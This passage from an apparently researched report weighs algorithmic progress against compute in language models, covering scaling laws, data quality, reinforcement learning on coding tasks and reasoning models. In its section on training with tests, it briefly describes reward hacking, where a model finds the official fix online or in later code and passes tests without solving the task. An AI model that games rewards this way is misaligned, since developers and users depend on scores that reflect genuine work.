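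Other objections are stronger. Developers of later models have had more time to target the benchmarks, and reasoning models substitute inference compute for training compute. MIRI's own check shows the second problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, a gain of roughly 40-fold per year. But that comparison used the newer model's reasoning mode, which generates so many more tokens that the newer model costs more to run than the larger, older one. Before post-training, the two models were about equally capable. The critic still agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold in the year to September 2026. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall.

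A comparison over a longer period gives a lower rate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho estimated an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Even a 2-fold annual gain compounds to more than 30-fold over five years. This estimate, too, may include help from larger models, which OpenAI could have used to train gpt-oss-20b.

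Ho's best guess for progress in methods, counting post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, so methods account for 59% of the growth in effective compute at the best guess, and for 30% and 71% at the ends of the interval. The evidence therefore leans towards methods but doesn't rule out the compute-first view. It leans less strongly for frontier progress than for catch-up progress, which several of the higher figures measure.

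### A bias that could run either way

The equation in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. To see what follows, Whitfill simplifies the equation to its data term, takes logarithms and adds a term $\epsilon$ for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for the year:

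$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - r_D t - \beta\epsilon$$

The rate of progress is $r_D/\beta$, so an error in $\beta$ causes an error in the rate. Researchers fitting the equation cannot observe $\epsilon$. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, researchers will attribute some of the methods' effect to the data, and so overestimate $\beta$ and underestimate the rate of progress. If instead developers with weaker methods compensate with more data, data will look less useful than it is, and researchers will underestimate $\beta$ and overestimate the rate.

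If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the published figures understate how much methods contribute. Mertens and colleagues' regression offers some support for that premise, since DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia all got more out of their compute than small developers did. But Whitfill describes how the opposite could happen. A developer with much better methods might already have the leading product with a modest amount of data, and so have no reason to use more, while a rival scales up to catch it. The critic of MIRI's estimate gave a similar account of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

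Whitfill offers one piece of evidence on the direction of the error, and it suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.04 or so that Ho and colleagues estimated. If that gap is taken at face value, their rate of progress is also about nine times too high. The halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the yearly gain would drop from 2.7-fold to about 12%.

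This correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. If methods had improved by 12% a year, they would have improved less than 2-fold between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, but comparing the two models suggests more than 30-fold. Whitfill's simulations give a better idea of how much the bias might matter. When the true growth rate was 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% if data and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much methods are assumed to vary between developers.

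Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher chooses the methods and how much compute to use with each. They can also separate the effects of algorithms from those of data, which none of the estimates so far do.

### How much of the gain is data

If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho doubts that algorithms can account for a gain that large. DeepSeek-V3 handles attention differently and activates only part of its network for each token, but both models are transformers. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some improvements grow with scale, which may explain part of the gain, and the other possible explanation is data.

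Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data, and that they should count data separately from algorithms and compute. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though he describes their architectures and training setups as practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, some of which happened to contain code or mathematics, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares training on such data to coaching a child for one particular exam.

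Developers spend heavily on such data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, had revenues of around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. It also pays for practice environments, such as copies of websites, terminals and file systems, where a model can learn through reinforcement learning. These environments may be the most relevant kind of data for coding.

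Millidge argues largely from experience in the field and says he has no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example also mixes two effects, because its dataset is larger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute. As a cleaner test, he proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same amount of compute.

*pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment close to that design. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using at most $10^{19}$ FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach the same score 12-fold. Switching from the GPT-2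 recipe to the recipe for OLMo 2, a recent open model, cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

When the researchers changed both together, the total gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so the improvements overlap when measured in compute. Both totals are far below the 729-fold that 3-fold a year would produce. The researchers expected a lower figure because some innovations only help in larger models or with longer texts, and they left out synthetic data and material written by experts.

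*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar view from another comparison. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while Nanochat, a small open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that makes better use of the chips, and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses by a writer with no experience of training language models. But if the hardware figure is right, the other factors together improved about 100-fold in seven years, or a little under 2-fold a year.

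The essay also questions a higher figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that better methods gave about a 4-fold gain each year. The essay suggests that such figures may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, which the company might record as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. But the growth in training compute already includes that gain, because it is calculated as if the extra chips worked as well as the old ones did.

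Distillation and synthetic data could explain some of the very fast estimates. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Anson Ho, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took only 3% as much compute to train. Gains like that make catch-up progress look rapid, but they cannot explain all of it. When Ho and colleagues added known distilled models back into their data, their estimate fell only slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. They caution that developers often don't disclose distillation, so the data probably already included some distilled models.

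Expert-written data and practice environments do not depend on a stronger model already existing, so they can improve frontier models too. It is less clear whether better filtering of web text can. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that it may help small models most. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger, messier collection than with many passes over a small, clean one. The stock of web text is also finite, and most of the collections the paper tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages.

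Their two-thirds share for data may not hold for programming either. The Pile, a dataset that includes code from GitHub, did much worse in the experiment than an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the tests were mostly questions in English prose. The researchers expect that coding benchmarks would give very different numbers.

They also warn against concluding that the algorithms mattered little. Much research on model design has aimed to make larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable as models grow or fitting longer texts into a chip's memory. That work has little effect at $10^{19}$ FLOP, but a run ten million times larger depends on it.

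## The case that the two cannot be separated

On the third view, the most important improvements to language models so far have been scale-dependent, so developers needed more chips to get most of the benefit from better algorithms. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then be a result of growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' evidence for this and argues that they may understate the case.

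### How a gain can grow with scale

Suppose that an old method and a new one both follow power laws, and that their losses approach the same minimum $E$ as compute $C$ grows:

$$L_{\text{old}} = E + A\,C^{-a} \qquad L_{\text{new}} = E + B\,C^{-b}$$

Giving the old method a budget of $C$ and the new one $C/f$, and setting the two losses equal, yields the compute-equivalent gain:

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

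When the exponents $a$ and $b$ are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. When $b$ is larger than $a$, the gain keeps rising with compute. If $b$ were twice $a$, for instance, the gain would grow as the square root of compute, so 100 times more compute would raise it tenfold.

### Most innovations bring small, constant gains

Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion). They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level reached by every version.

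| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling signals between layers) | Before each layer's main step instead of after | 1.87× |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function (the non-linear step in a layer) | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
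| Learning-rate schedule | Any of three common ones | under 1.05× |

The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured 7.9-fold. They argue that the parts of a recipe suit one another, so replacing a single part with an older one reduces efficiency more than replacing them all.

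The size of the overlap depends on the method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the shortfall for the newer components may be modest. Either way, all the improvements in the experiment combined, including the Transformer, gave less than a tenfold gain at this scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

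### The Transformer's advantage grows

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted power laws to the best results. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the two Transformer curves run almost parallel. Swapping the optimizer also left the exponent nearly unchanged.

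The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The gap widens because the two architectures have different exponents. Lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 above the minimum takes an LSTM about 98 times as much compute, since $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.067} \approx 98$, but a Transformer only about 27 times as much. The ratio of 98 to 27 is 3.6, close to the measured rise from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7.

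These exponents make it hard to divide credit between algorithms and chips. Giving a Transformer ten times more compute improves it as much as giving an LSTM about 24 times more ($10^{0.093/0.067} \approx 24$). An analyst who measures progress from the LSTM would attribute a factor of 10 to compute and the remaining factor of 2.4 to better algorithms, even though the developer only added compute.

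An older experiment suggests why the gap exists. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later ones. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly, whereas an LSTM has to compress them into its memory. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the Kaplan experiment, and the shorter length may have hidden some of the Transformer's advantage.

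### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change was in how to spend a compute budget. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters $N$ against tokens $D$. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute $C$ should go into a bigger model, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ as $C^{0.27}$. A developer who followed this rule with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

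Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. Repeating one of the analyses on code from GitHub gave a similar result.

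The budget that DeepMind had spent on its Gopher model, $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, makes a good worked example. Gundlach and colleagues write Kaplan's rule as

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\,C^{0.73} \qquad D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

which gives a model of about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann's fitted scaling law then predicts how far each allocation falls short of the minimum loss, with $406.4/N^{0.34}$ as the error from limited size and $410.7/D^{0.28}$ as the error from limited data. The table applies it to Kaplan's rule, to Gopher as DeepMind built it, and to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their result. The entries are rounded.

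| Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Kaplan's rule makes the model so large that nearly all the remaining error comes from a shortage of training text. Using a smaller model and more text, as Chinchilla did, slightly increases the error from model size but halves the error from limited data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and took less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

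Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. GPT-3 and Gopher had used one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other researchers have since replicated the finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, though one group found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

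By the same formulas, correcting Kaplan's rule gives a gain of only about 1.2-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP, but 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and about 14-fold at Gopher's budget. The early experiments used small models, for which the two rules give similar results, so the mistake was hard to see until training runs had grown. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all runs and measured some losses partway through a run, which made training on less text look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length.

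The 14-fold figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Gopher had fewer parameters relative to its training data than the rule recommends, so the formulas give a gain of about 4.5-fold for that model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers used, so their calculation shows only how much the correction could have contributed.

### Adding up the gains

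Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the level that a trend line for notable AI models reaches in 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Moving to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule supplies 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold. Everything else supplies 2.6-fold, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token and which the paper credits with a 2-fold gain on the basis of other studies. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for

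$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 88\%$$

of the total. Essays from 2026, including those by Forethought and Epoch AI, quote totals above 20,000-fold, which come from the paper's first version.

A 3,360-fold gain from algorithmic innovations between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure from Ho and colleagues. For models trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, though, the same innovations could give only about a 20-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare that with the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would bring in a decade. For very small models, then, chips may have improved faster than algorithms.

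### Fast progress from one baseline, none from another

A gain that grows with compute also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same algorithms but more compute each time. Compared with LSTMs, the models gain about 63% in efficiency each year, or about 19-fold in six years. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are twice as efficient at both the start and the end, so the growth rate is zero.

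Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how much the developer's recipe has improved. This matters for forecasts that extend a historical rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate could stay high when measured against an old design even if researchers find nothing that improves on current models.

It is less clear how far this problem distorts the older estimate. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the dataset of Ho and colleagues contains models trained with similar compute in different years. If the later models were no better, the statistical fit should show no progress, regardless of how Transformers compared with LSTMs. The argument is right in principle, but compute and publication date are closely correlated, which weakens the test.

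### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, thinks scale dependence could plausibly explain much of the progress he measured, but he also calls the extrapolation heroic. The LSTM results stop several orders of magnitude below the scale at which the 3,360-fold figure applies, and that scale is far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 1,500 times as much compute as that.

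Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction to test how much the total gain depends on it. When they held the losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they let the losses at small scale shift too, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. A slightly different exponent would have removed the rough agreement with Ho and colleagues, so that agreement is weak confirmation. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every version, so their share is more robust than the total.

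The LSTM exponent could also be wrong because of poor tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tried adding a second layer, which made their LSTM worse, but better tuning might still narrow the gap with Transformers.

Mixture-of-experts models may have the opposite effect. The paper treats their 2-fold gain as constant, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates it at 7-fold for $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other at 20-fold for $10^{20}$. The studies disagree about the size, but if either is roughly right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the progress.

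The total leaves out better data. The experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* found a 12-fold gain from data at $10^{19}$ FLOP, more than enough to fill the remaining gap of 6.5, although it covered different years and measured performance on exam-style questions instead of loss. Forethought also cites a paper reporting that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter data at all, which supports the suspicion that filtering mainly helps small runs.

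The scale-dependence argument fits recent progress least well. The best models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and an algorithm whose benefits grow with compute cannot explain that. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause. The evidence that algorithms and chips cannot be separated is therefore fairly strong for pre-training up to 2023, when training scale was growing quickly, but much weaker for later progress.

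### What "algorithmic progress" lumps together

Byrnes thinks much of the confusion comes from using one name for several kinds of change. His essay, which draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, distinguishes five kinds.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture-of-experts | Under 10-fold since 2018, leaving out the Transformer and Chinchilla |
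| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimizations for a given hardware setup | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, but he has no overall figure |
| Changes that efficiency does not capture well | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, use of tools | None |

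A gain of under 10-fold since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below the usual estimates. Byrnes thinks the 8-month halving time from Ho and colleagues comes mostly from counting the Transformer's growing advantage as new progress. He is just as sceptical of Dario Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year, which would be about 16,000-fold over seven years of work on Transformers. Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the whole period. Byrnes accepts that the rate may have risen a little but doubts it rose much, since the easiest improvements should have come first.

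He is right that this kind of work has limits. Engineers can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit, so the work can't deliver a tenfold gain every two years indefinitely. But each new chip or larger cluster brings new inefficiencies to remove, so the gains can recur.

Byrnes also disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues on details. He puts the gain from mixture-of-experts higher, at 3-fold, and doubts their figure of up to 1.68-fold for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. He believes that figure comes from a comparison with a tokenizer built for English but used on many languages. He also finds it odd that they explained so much of the measured progress without counting longer context, and suspects that minor errors elsewhere made up the difference.

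One commenter thought Byrnes's own figure was too low and listed more than a dozen innovations in recent Chinese models that the experiments had not covered, including an optimizer called Muon that might alone account for a 2-fold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper was meant to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023. The same commenter noted that Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, despite its lopsided allocation. Byrnes suggested that DeepMind's much larger collection of books could explain this. Nobody in the exchange could settle whether the advantage came from data or from training technique.

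Another commenter objected to treating reinforcement learning as separate from efficiency. A small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it, which is an efficiency gain by the standard definition. The commenter added that the practice tasks would be useless without the algorithm, so it makes little sense to ask which caused more of the improvement.

Some algorithmic gains may depend on the compute that better chips provide. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is probably scale-dependent, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, and because small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. No experiment has yet measured how the gain from this training changes with compute.

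## What raised coding ability in particular

Most estimates of how much algorithms and computing power have contributed to AI progress come from models that predict ordinary text or answer exam questions. These estimates may not hold for programming, where models can learn from a huge amount of published code and tests can grade their attempts automatically.

Progress seems to have sped up once developers began training models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon, which is based mostly on software tasks, started growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train this way. But we can't tell from the timing whether the new training or the extra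 compute for it mattered more, because developers introduced them together.

### Training on code

OpenAI's Codex (2021) was an early language model specialised for code. It wrote short Python programs and powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. In the same year, Austin and colleagues tested more general models, with 244 million to 137 billion parameters, on short Python tasks. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the models' scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of their size, and fine-tuning on examples raised the scores significantly further.

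Training on code involves both drivers, because larger models take more compute to train and choosing better examples counts as algorithmic efficiency.

A model trained on a lot of code might simply recall programs similar to the one it has to write. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *SWE-AGI* by testing models in MoonBit, a new programming language largely absent from training data. Each of the 22 tasks is to build a complete piece of software, such as a parser for the C language, from its official specification. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, completed 19. It may still have drawn on parsers it had seen in other languages, but it could not have copied their code.

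### Reinforcement learning on tests

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training tasks, for an FAQ that Epoch AI published in January 2026. For a typical coding task, the training they describe works like this:

1. A developer takes a copy of a software project at a point in its history when it had a known bug, and writes an instruction to fix it.
2. The model works in an environment, often an isolated container, where it can read and edit the files and run commands.
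3. It makes many separate attempts at the same task.
4. A grader runs the project's tests on each attempt. Some tests check that the bug has gone, and others check that the model hasn't broken anything that worked before.
5. The training algorithm compares the scores and adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

In a common version of step 5, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average reward $\bar{r}$ for that task:

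$$a_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task, and an attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each success a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training reinforces the successes and discourages the failures. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

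The starting model therefore has to succeed occasionally. If its chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. If it solves the task in only 0.1% of attempts, its chance in 64 attempts is 6%. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. As the model improves, it begins to solve harder tasks, and a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

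Like training on code, this method depends on both algorithms and chips. The rule for updating the model is an algorithm and the tasks are data, but generating the attempts takes compute, and so does pre-training a model good enough to sometimes succeed. Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to build. Mechanize, a startup in this business, estimates that developers then spend about $2,400 on compute to train on it. The compute therefore costs more than most tasks do, and it is wasted if the task is badly made.

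The tests are also an imperfect measure of good software. A model might find the official fix online or, if the developer has prepared the project carelessly, in later versions of the code. Learning to earn the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking, and the interviewees said resistance to it was the most important quality of an environment. Tests can also miss differences between honest solutions. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass while a few make better engineering trade-offs. These tasks closely resemble SWE-bench, so training on them could raise benchmark scores faster than it raises a model's usefulness to a software team.

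### How far more reinforcement learning goes

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how a model improves as developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly to train a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve:

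$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and $C$ is the compute spent so far. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B$ at 2, close to the value for their best recipe in one set of runs, the model makes 80% of its gain by twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% by four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Further compute adds little unless the developer changes the recipe or the model.

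Some changes to the training method make training faster, and others raise the ceiling on performance. Letting the model generate new attempts while training continued kept the chips busier, which mainly improved speed. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Such a change has no finite compute-equivalent gain at high scores, because a recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 can't reach a pass rate of 0.55 however long the developer trains. The usual logarithmic split of credit then doesn't work. In practice the effect is smaller, because the benefits of different changes overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed the more precise arithmetic from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, although a larger model did worse.

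Pre-training compute matters here too. The larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its estimated performance ceiling was much higher. Raising the answer limit from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 slowed training at first but also raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so part of the progress in reinforcement learning depends on scale, as it does in pre-training.

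A developer can use the curve to predict the result of a long run from its early stages. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the model's performance followed the prediction up to 100,000. That test covered only a doubling of compute, whereas reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3.

The evidence is also thinner for code. Khatri and colleagues made one run on mathematics and code together, in which both pass rates stayed close to the predicted curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions at up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning, where training is noisier. It compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law:

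$$R = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, with no ceiling. Both formulas fitted the training data almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, because most runs end before the curve flattens. The close fit therefore doesn't show which formula is right, even though they give very different forecasts.

### Longer reasoning

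Reinforcement learning also taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more inference compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. It did this by fitting a curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's models. By this estimate, the version of o1 that reasons longest did as well on a set of graduate-level science questions as GPT-4o would have with 9 times its pre-training compute.

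Comparisons of other OpenAI and Anthropic models, on that test and two mathematics tests, mostly showed gains of between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The researchers thought the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so by this measure almost all of the first reasoning models' gain came from a better method and from inference compute.

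Epoch AI separated the gain from training from the gain from longer reasoning by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on and off. Each contributed about half of the total on a logarithmic scale, so a 10-fold gain breaks down into roughly 3-fold from training and 3-fold from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning requires more computation at every use, because the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with it on.

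These figures are rough, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also don't include code. Epoch AI expects the benefits to be larger in mathematics and programming than in subjects where answers are harder to check. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

The training half of the gain took little compute only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. A tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pre-training compute, and a second would bring it to nearly four times pre-training compute. As developers scale up reinforcement learning, a gain that began as algorithmic therefore comes to depend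 on more compute.

### What moved OpenAI's contest ratings

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* comes closest to showing each cause's separate effect on coding ability. OpenAI simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers solve algorithmic problems in timed contests and earn a rating. The contests all took place after the models' training data cut-off, and OpenAI also searched for signs that the models had seen the problems. The table shows the ratings in order.

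| System | Change from the row above | Rating | Percentile of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | Reinforcement learning and reasoning | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | Further training | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | Extra reinforcement learning on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a filter | Discards programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with full selection | Chooses among many candidate programs | 2214 | 98th |
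| o3, early version | Much more reinforcement learning, no hand-built selection | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training on code added 134 points, and the software that chose among the model's answers added another 407. Of those 407 points, 285 came from running the programs and discarding those that failed the public tests, which was more than twice the gain from the extra training.

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Selection software ran them on model-generated test inputs, grouped together programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. The system scored 213 points out of 600. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored about 156, so better selection added about 57 points.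 When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, because the model had already written many correct programs that the software had failed to select.

o3 scored 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which it had used the most inference compute. During training o3 had picked up a checking method of its own. For a hard problem it often wrote a slow but simple program alongside the fast one, and compared their answers on small inputs. Reinforcement learning had replaced much of what engineers had previously built by hand.

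The gains extended to ordinary software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored about 8 percentage points above GPT-4o, o1 about 9 points above o1-preview, and o3 about 23 points above o1. OpenAI attributes the last jump to significantly more training compute but doesn't say how much more or separate its effect from that of changes in method or data. The tools also differed. OpenAI hadn't trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so the company used the open-source program Agentless to turn the model's answers into fixes.

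### Software around the model

Agentless is agent software, which gives a model tools, returns the results and determines the model's next input. Better agent software is an algorithmic gain in the broad sense, because it raises an existing model's score without further training. But it often does this by having the model run tests, read the errors and try again, which uses inference compute.

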